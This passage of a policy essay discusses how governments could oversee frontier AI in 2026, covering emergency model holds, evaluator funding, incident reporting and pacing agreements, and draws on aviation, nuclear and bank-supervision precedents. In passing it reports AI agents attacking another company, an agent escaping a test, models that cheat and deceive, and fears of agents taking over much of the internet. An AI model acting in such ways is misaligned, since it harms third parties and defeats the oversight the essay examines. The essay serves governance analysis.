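Anthropic's proposals did change, as Karpf said they would, first becoming weaker and then stronger. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would let an agency act if a developer's models posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and it suggested pooling the money that pays evaluators. The October draft bill required the harm to be imminent. It also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft also left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. In November, Amodei asked for much stronger powers.

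Amodei's defenders can point out that he has asked for laws binding every American frontier developer, which goes well beyond self-regulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also describes his more personal reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group. Calvin had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its draft bill and $500 billion of computing deals. Amodei answered with decisions that had worked against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53. Both lists can be accurate, because a company that sometimes gives up money for safety still has a stake in the rules. Lawmakers should therefore use its expertise without letting it choose the thresholds.

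Other critics fear rules that are too strict for everyone except the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established developers could afford to comply. It also claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If those claims are right, the Accenture contract is the more serious conflict, since Anthropic could end it after a critical report. METR's link to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy would be weaker, but readers of METR's reports should still know about it.

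Anthropic's June framework would exempt small companies by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That protects start-ups, but a company that grows past the threshold would face new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. An expensive licence keeps competitors out, whereas a cap on how fast anyone may advance the frontier restrains the leader first and lets others catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They recommend preparing for it without creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

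Events in June made the fear of arbitrary government harder to dismiss. On 10 June Amodei argued that the government should have a legal power to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Two days later the government shut off Anthropic's best models. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* complains that there was no published policy to analyse. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had played down Mythos and then praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model that he considered similar. Anthropic was formally free to release Fable 5, but *Leviathan Waking* argues that a company the administration saw as a political enemy needed explicit permission in practice.

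This is a strong argument against giving officials unlimited power, but not against a law. Officials acted without one in June, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicts that such interventions will become more frequent. A law could at least specify what officials must prove and to whom. Anthropic's framework offers several limits that lawmakers could choose from. One would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, and another would let developers ask a court for a fast review. A third would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That last limit would make political abuse harder, but if the outside evaluators missed a danger, officials who had noticed it could not act.

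An official can also abuse a power by refusing to use it. Thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would put a single official, appointed by the commerce secretary, in charge of enforcement, including an emergency power to shut models down. If that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the Act would also displace the states. Thezvi had not yet studied the bill in full, but the concern applies to any law that relies on one appointee.

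### Testing the remedies

Writing down reasons takes little time. The FAA changed its mind on 13 March 2019 and explained why the same day, in an emergency order a few pages long. Lutnick could have done the same in June, leaving out technical details that would help attackers. Agencies should also have to explain decisions not to act. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes did not become public until a House hearing in December 2019. If the agency had published it a year earlier, with its reasons for letting the MAX fly, pilots and foreign regulators could have challenged those reasons three months before the second crash.

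Appeals can be quick too. A pilot whose licence the FAA revokes in an emergency has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days, and the revocation stays in force in the meantime. Under that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the Fable 5 order by 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted it. But appeals are biased towards release, because a developer will appeal against a hold, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm usually do not know to appeal against its release. If an agency can be overruled only when it blocks a release, it will learn to approve releases. To correct this, a law could let embedded evaluators or the agency's own dissenting staff appeal against an approval.

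An emergency order that expires forces officials to look at the case again. They need a way to renew it, because a fixed 14-day limit on the Boeing 737 MAX grounding would have put a dangerous aircraft back in the air. But renewal can become routine. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and for more than 40 years presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Renewal is a better check when someone other than the official who issued the order decides. Anthropic's framework would let an agency impose a temporary remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it.

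Published dissent shows outsiders a decision's weak points. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 4 to 1 to license the Vogtle reactors in 2012. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because he wanted a binding promise that the plant would make the safety changes recommended after the Fukushima accident. The licence was still valid, and the public knew which risk the majority had accepted. NRC staff can also file formal disagreements, which a panel reviews. But a company's lawyers can use a published dissent to challenge a decision to hold back a model, so officials may put less in writing.

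None of this helps if staff are afraid to object. In 2016, a representative at Boeing raised concerns about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data, but the concerns never reached the FAA. These problems later contributed to both crashes. A law passed in December 2020 protects employees of aircraft manufacturers from retaliation when they report safety problems. Anthropic's framework would give employees of AI companies the same protection and ban contracts that stop them from reporting. Legal protection usually applies only after someone has lost a job, so anonymity may protect staff better. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give objectors' names only to an independent supervisor and publish the name of whoever overrode them. In a small evaluation team, however, colleagues will often guess who objected.

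*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on who should pay for inspections. It studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much the funding mattered on its own. A pollution reading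 is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer.

Nuclear companies pay most of the NRC's budget, yet its critics call it too strict. The companies cannot choose another regulator or withhold the fees, so paying gives them little influence. AI developers could safely pay for evaluations on the same terms, which are close to the common fund and random assignment in Anthropic's June framework. But an independent budget does not stop a politician from dismissing a regulator, as happened to the NRC commissioner in 2025. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore ask who can fire a supervisor, as well as who pays them.

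A body that made a bad decision should not be the one to investigate it. In 1974, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. The board cannot order changes, but the department must respond in writing to each of its recommendations within 90 days. The board reported 32 days after the 737-9 accident that four bolts appeared to have been missing. Its final report took 17 months and criticised both Boeing and the FAA. An AI investigator would need to publish preliminary findings at least as quickly as the board did, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time the full report is ready.

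The NTSB investigates accidents, so it rarely examines a decision to keep a safe aircraft on the ground. An AI investigator that examined only accidents would add to the pressure on officials to avoid disasters no matter what benefits are lost. It could instead review a random sample of the agency's decisions each year, including holds, and publish what each hold prevented or delayed. Developers eventually release many of the models they hold back, and what happens after release would give the investigator some evidence of whether the fear was justified.

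## Building a body that can decide in days

An independent body can still be too slow. In June, US officials shut off Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's call but took 18 days to restore it. Preparation explains part of the difference. The Commerce Department already had a type of letter that could restrict exports immediately, but nobody had prepared a test for when the model could safely return.

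### What has to exist before the warning

A body that tests AI needs people it can move to an urgent case. Developers can easily move staff. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams. A small agency has few people to move, so it needs a reserve of outside experts who have agreed in advance to come for a few days. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says that government struggles to compete with private salaries and should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". People who have finished a tour could join the reserve, but those who now work for a developer should not test a rival's model.

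The agency also needs someone on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. An agency could manage with one duty officer at a time, who can wake the testers when needed. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. If that team reported something serious on a Friday night, an agency that kept office hours wouldn't see the report until Monday.

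The body's members need security clearances before an emergency, because an American top-secret clearance often takes more than six months to get. The developer also needs cleared staff, or it cannot respond to secret evidence about its own model.

Testers also need accounts on each released model and enough computing power to run hundreds of tests overnight. Anthropic has promised the US government significant computing power for testing. This would help, but an agency should keep some computing power of its own in case it has a dispute with the developer whose model it is testing.

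An agency can write most of an emergency order in advance, leaving blanks for the model, the evidence and the expiry date. It should draft several orders of different strengths, because tired officials are likely to use whatever is ready.

The body should also know whom to call. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reports that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair gathered the heads of large banks at short notice to discuss cyberattack risks. Regulators had already classified all these banks as important to the whole financial system, so nobody had to work out whom to invite. An AI agency could keep a similar list of developers, cloud companies and major users, with a night-time phone number for each.

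### What the public testing bodies have

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That would pay about 25 people at the salary Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, and leave nothing for computers. A bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte would double the amount. He thinks the agency will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would require.

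CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's successor left in July after three months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since then. The government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

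The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hope the arrangement will bring the agency more money and influence, while critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the staff's findings. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

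Even good findings may have little effect. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the shutdown, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Developers and other agencies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Britain spends much more on UK AISI than the United States spends on CAISI. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million and just under $60 million, respectively. The estimates may differ because they refer to different years. UK AISI's own 2025 figure of £66 million is closer to the higher one.

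| Body | Money | Staff | Testing record | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Tests continue, but it has published no assessments since June 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, as of 2025 | More than 100 technical staff, as of 2025 | More than 30 models from November 2023 to December 2025 | No |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with safety testing, besides its own running costs | About 125 in 2025, many of them not working on safety | Enforcement powers only since August 2026 | Yes, through the European Commission |

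The EU AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. It has the strongest legal powers of the three but much less testing experience than UK AISI.

UK AISI seems to make good use of its larger budget. The developers' system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

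Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testers are for if companies also hire outside evaluators. In an emergency, a government body can use secret intelligence and compare several companies' models without a contract with each, which a hired evaluator usually can't do. But the government body would need better tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, says there is still no standard way to test whether AI agents act safely. Checking only that an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way, so testers need a record of every step.

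### Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, prefers comparisons with aviation and securities regulation. According to Asianet Newsable, he told CNBC that the government had promoted aviation and safety together, as well as investment and investor protection when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bank supervision is a closer model for urgent decisions, because supervisors watch a company for years and may then have to act in a weekend. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 tested both their monitoring and their ability to act quickly.

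Examiners review a bank's records, rate its management and finances, and tell it in writing what to fix. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

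Supervisors noticed many of the weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in a crisis. The following summer they lowered its management rating and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that depositors would have access to all their money on Monday. The Federal Reserve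 also offered loans to other banks so they would not have to sell their bonds at a loss.

The emergency power worked faster partly because Congress had already decided who could use it and on what grounds. The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which would have left large depositors waiting for some of their money. A 1991 law allows an exception if the usual method would seriously damage the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must agree that it would. The run had also made the danger clear, and the officials had to finish before markets opened on Monday.

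The examiners had none of these advantages. They had to build a case against a profitable bank, and no deadline forced them to finish. The emergency decision also gave depositors something they wanted, whereas an order in 2022 would have cost the bank money, and the bank would probably have disputed it.

The emergency power protected depositors, but only after the bank had failed. The FDIC later estimated the cost at about $16 billion for this bank and another that failed that weekend. An emergency order can likewise stop an AI model from causing more harm, but only earlier supervision can prevent the first harm. An AI supervisor should therefore set a deadline for fixing each serious problem it finds, and specify in advance a limit on the model that takes effect if the developer misses the deadline.

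The Federal Reserve published its own review on 28 April 2023. It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and had not made it act quickly enough to fix the ones they did identify. It also blamed looser rules for banks of this size and a policy shift that had made supervision less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them.

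Michael Barr, who led the review, had been the Federal Reserve's top supervisor since July 2022, so he was judging events he had partly overseen. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that the rest of the board had no part in preparing the review. But Congress's auditors also found that supervisors had been too slow to force changes.

Barr (2025) warns in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* of growing pressure to weaken bank supervision again by cutting examiners' coverage and diluting ratings. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct work on dangers from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Anyone who models AI oversight on bank supervision should give inspectors the same access but avoid the reluctance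 to use what they find.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues more broadly that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A model's danger depends partly on the tools and computing power available to it, and rules based on its technical features soon go out of date. Supervising companies would also save time in an emergency, because officials would already know the developer's systems and staff.

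In July the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop the plan after technology leaders complained about ad hoc decisions. FINRA does not have to follow government pay scales, so a similar body might recruit testers more easily than CAISI does. Like any evaluator paid by developers, it would need safeguards against industry influence.

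### Reporting incidents

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots may find it easier to confide in NASA because it can't take away their licences.

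AI developers need something similar. Anthropic found its own unauthorised break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. In March, participants at a roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, suggested confidential, non-punitive reporting of AI incidents in finance (FSOC, 2026).

Clayton sounds less forgiving. In October he called incident reporting a central priority for his task force, which was considering making it mandatory, and said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. His example was a series of tests in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The two approaches can be combined by requiring companies by law to report serious harm to an enforcement agency, while a separate body with no power to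 punish collects confidential reports of near misses.

Reporting deadlines should depend on what the report is for. Anthropic's June framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. California's usual limit is also 15 days, and New York's is 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for an initial report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. American banks have to tell their regulator about a major computer incident within 36 hours.

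Fifteen days is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong, but an agency that has to act over a weekend needs to hear within hours. A developer could send a few sentences straight away and the full report later. Regulators should not punish the developer for honest errors in the first message, or its lawyers will delay the message until they are sure of every word.

### Rehearsing an emergency

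On its last evening in business, Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve. It had not tested its ability to do so in 2022 and had arranged too little collateral, so it could not get enough money in time. The loan facility had existed for decades, but a bank that has never practised using one may not discover problems until it urgently needs the money.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an early AI exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to discuss how they would respond to a cybersecurity incident involving AI. About 150 people took part in a second exercise in San Francisco that September, based on an incident at a financial company. The main result was a guide, published in January 2025, on what companies should report to CISA and how the agency would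 share it. The exercises focused on cooperation and sharing information, so they did not test whether officials could decide to withdraw a model.

RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises closer to that decision. Players act as the president's national security advisers during a crisis in which AI may be out of control. They have struggled to choose a response before knowing whether a foreign government, criminals or an AI system was behind the attacks. An agency could make this easier by preparing measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as limiting a model's cyber functions. Discussions of this kind show more about what people would like to do than about whether the phone numbers work or whether a developer can block one function without breaking the rest.

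The Super Intelligence Force's duties include planning responses to AI threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. The force should test those plans with an unannounced weekend drill, timing how long officials take to reach the developer, reproduce a fault and sign an order. The drill should continue until the model is back in service, because in June restoring service took far longer than shutting it down.

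### Radical optionality

This preparation costs money, and governments would have to spend it before they knew which dangers would appear. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should spend it anyway. They want governments to build the ability to regulate AI now but avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly needed.

The argument rests on five assumptions. AI that transforms society may arrive within about ten years, and its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some government control because it has military uses. Building competent institutions takes years, so governments cannot wait until the uncertainty is resolved. The last assumption matters most, and CAISI's record supports it. The agency would have to find a director, hire testers and get them clearances even if Congress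 gave it $100 million tomorrow.

Winter and Bullock recommend requiring developers to report information, protecting employees who raise concerns, sharing information with allies, writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly, building capacity to test models before release, and setting voluntary security standards. Xavier similarly wants public institutions to track AI's abilities continuously and to choose rules that would work whether progress slows, holds steady, or speeds up.

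One objection is that the proposal would burden companies more than its supporters admit. Winter and Bullock say the burden would be negligible, but they also recommend mandatory testing. If a test delayed a release by 30 days, the burden on the developer would not be negligible.

A rough calculation is a better guide to budgets than their claim that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth paying for. That claim would justify spending any amount. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.9 percentage points. People can disagree about whether it would reduce the risk that much.

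A stronger objection from critics of government power is that flexible rules give officials more discretion, and officials used broad discretion badly in June. A government may also use a capable agency for purposes its designers never intended. But this objection applies mainly to flexible powers, since testers who can reproduce a jailbreak overnight would help under any law and could prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

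People who think the danger has already arrived may instead ask why governments should still put off binding rules after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, which leaves open who decides that it has. Governments could solve this by choosing the triggers now. For example, they could agree that another such attack would make outside review of internal testing compulsory. Committing to a rule in advance would give up some of the flexibility that the proposal is meant to preserve.

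### A warning on a Friday

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher finds a way past the cyber safeguards of a widely used model and sends a credible report to a government agency on a Friday afternoon. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the agency has the legal power to restrict part or all of it.

| Time | Hours since the warning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 2 p.m. | 0 | The duty officer logs the report and calls the developer's emergency contact |
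| 3 p.m. | 1 | On-call testers and the developer separately try to reproduce the bypass |
| 6 p.m. | 4 | Both confirm that it works, but they don't know how much it would help an attacker |
| 7 p.m. | 5 | A named official hears the testers and the developer, then signs an order limiting cyber functions for 72 hours |
| 8 p.m. | 6 | The developer starts sending cybersecurity requests to an older model, and the agency tells users what has changed, why, and when the order expires |
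| Saturday, 9 a.m. | 19 | Testers begin comparing the model with weaker public models on 100 harder tasks |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | 52 | Testers send the results to the developer and to a second official, who took no part in Friday's decision |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | 68 | The second official hears both sides and ends, renews or tightens the order |
| 2 p.m. | 72 | If the order has ended, the developer restores the functions for a tenth of users and watches for misuse |
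| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | 96 | The developer restores them for everyone |

On Friday evening, the official has to choose before the comparison is ready. Suppose leaving the model alone for three days would cause 1,000 units of harm if the bypass gives attackers a serious new ability. A full shutdown would prevent all the harm, but users would lose 30 units of benefit. A partial limit would prevent 90% of the harm, and users would lose 3 units.

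| Chance that the bypass is serious | Expected loss with no action | With a partial limit | With a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 30 |
| 40% | 400 | 43 | 30 |

The partial limit is best if the chance of serious danger is between about 0.3% and 27%. The testers estimated it at about 10% on Friday, so the official does not need a precise figure to justify the order. The official can also exempt vetted security teams, which would reduce the burden on defenders. The public notice should name the affected functions and the evidence needed to restore them, without describing the bypass.

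By Sunday, the testers have found that the model completes 61 of the 100 tasks with the bypass and the best weaker model completes 58. With so few tasks, a gap of three could easily be random. If the comparison misses a serious gain 2% of the time and correctly clears a harmless bypass 95% of the time, this result cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.2%. The second official should therefore end the order. If the weaker model had completed only 12 tasks, the chance of danger would probably have risen above 27%, and the official should have considered a full shutdown until the developer fixed the safeguard.

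Real cases will often be less clear-cut. The testers may fail to reproduce the bypass, or the 100 tasks may not cover what an attacker would do. If the comparison is inconclusive on Monday, the official can renew the partial limit. Users lose 3 units with each renewal, so the agency could renew it nine times before their total loss matched that of a single three-day shutdown. The official should have to give a fresh reason each time, because a limit that does little harm per renewal could easily become permanent.

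## When rivals do not stop

Holding back a model achieves less if a competitor releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime. A developer deciding whether to wait therefore has to guess what its rivals will do, and they have good reason to keep their plans secret.

### How a rival changes the sum

Let *q* be the chance that a rival releases a model with the same dangerous ability, and no better safeguards, while the developer is still checking its own. If the rival's model would do the harm anyway, the check prevents only a fraction 1 − *q* of what it otherwise would, so waiting pays when

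*p·s·H*·(1 − *q*) > *c·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f·F*

In the earlier example of the rule for waiting, the check prevented 120 of expected harm and caused a loss of 79.6. If *q* is 0.5, the check prevents only 60, and the developer should release the model. Release becomes the better choice once *q* passes about one third. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was in effect arguing that *q* was already 1 for the abilities in Amazon's report, because weaker public models had them too.

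This version of the rule assumes that a rival's model would do all the harm that the developer's own would have done. That is roughly true of misuse, since a criminal can use either model, but it is false if the danger is that the developer's own model escapes the developer's control. For example, a competitor's launch would not have made OpenAI's tests in July safer for Hugging Face.

A hold may also persuade a rival to wait, or give defenders time to repair their software before the rival's model arrives. If the rival releases its model anyway, users lose less from the delay because they can switch to that model. The table starts from *q* = 0.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

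| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's model would do all the same harm | 60 | 79.6 | Release |
| Half the harm would come from the developer's own model escaping | 90 | 79.6 | Wait |
| The hold lowers the chance of a rival release to 30% | 84 | 79.6 | Wait |
| Defenders use the time to halve the harm a rival's model can do | 90 | 79.6 | Wait |
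| If the rival releases, it does so on the first day, and its model suits users just as well | 60 | 49.6 | Wait |

The last row shows how far a company's interests can differ from everyone else's. If a developer holds back a model, customers who switch to a rival lose little, but the developer loses their business. Competition can therefore mean that society loses less from a delay while the company that has to decide loses more.

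### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and wins, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes.

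Whether the first country should rush depends on how much it values each outcome. Suppose it assigns a value of 100 to a surviving world that it leads, 70 to one that the two countries share, and 40 to one that its rival leads. If both rush, each is equally likely to lead. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the first country's expected results.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
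|---|---|---|
| **First country goes slowly** | 63 | 16 |
| **First country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

Each country does best to rush if its rival rushes, but to go slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the main task is to convince each side that the other will keep it.

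The result depends on how much joint restraint would reduce the risk. With these values, if going slowly lowered the risk only to 40%, the shared outcome would be worth 42, and the first country would do better by rushing whatever its rival did. If going slowly lowered the risk below about 29%, the first country would do better by going slowly as long as its rival did too. Research on how to use extra time to reduce risk therefore also makes agreements easier to keep.

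Carlsmith's point matters because assuming a rival will cheat can be self-fulfilling. But he accepts that a player who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, and one such player is enough to make cooperation fail in a stag hunt.

### The call to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one developer from slowing down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording. The signatories knew the technology well, but most lacked the authority to hold back a model at their own companies.

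In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a plan. He gave two reasons for acting now: the speed-up from AI-assisted research and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought an earlier call for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study those faults directly, and Amodei believes that another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This is his judgement rather than a measured result, and it depends on whether lessons from today's models still apply to later ones.

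His first step, embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between companies. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that these agreements could include checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software by itself would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer could continue. Developers could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

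Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Unlike an endorsement, Altman's matching promise on evaluators was something outsiders could check, and OpenAI has only partly kept it.

During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon, less than three weeks after Hassabis's endorsement. Anthropic and OpenAI each released more models in November. These releases were consistent with Amodei's proposal, which asked for slower progress, not a halt. Anthropic also may not have known about OpenAI's pause when it released Opus 5.5. But it is hard to find a case in 2026 where one company's hold led a rival to delay a model. Until there is one, a developer should be cautious about assuming that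 its hold will lower *q*.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

American antitrust law may forbid the agreement that would help most, a joint promise by rival companies to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright, including deals between competitors merely to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such a deal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

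Rivals who agree not to compete may break antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected public safety as a defence for avoiding competition.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over an alleged pact to slow their products. The complaint relies on public statements and does not claim the safety worries are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some coordination would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for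 several weeks. The consumers cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. They want three times their losses and a court order to stop the alleged pact. In late October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could move its part of the case to private arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

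Public statements show that executives shared an opinion, but they don't prove that the executives agreed to act together. The releases that followed may even help the companies in court, because a pact to slow down is hard to prove when everyone kept launching products. But the threat of a lawsuit may still stop cautious lawyers from approving useful conversations between companies.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "moat-digging" because he suspects that an exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials think existing law already allows genuine safety work. The head of the Justice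 Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

The officials are probably right about much of what developers need to share. A 2014 policy lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats, and a warning about how an agent escaped from a test would be similar. Mondaq points out that the policy doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

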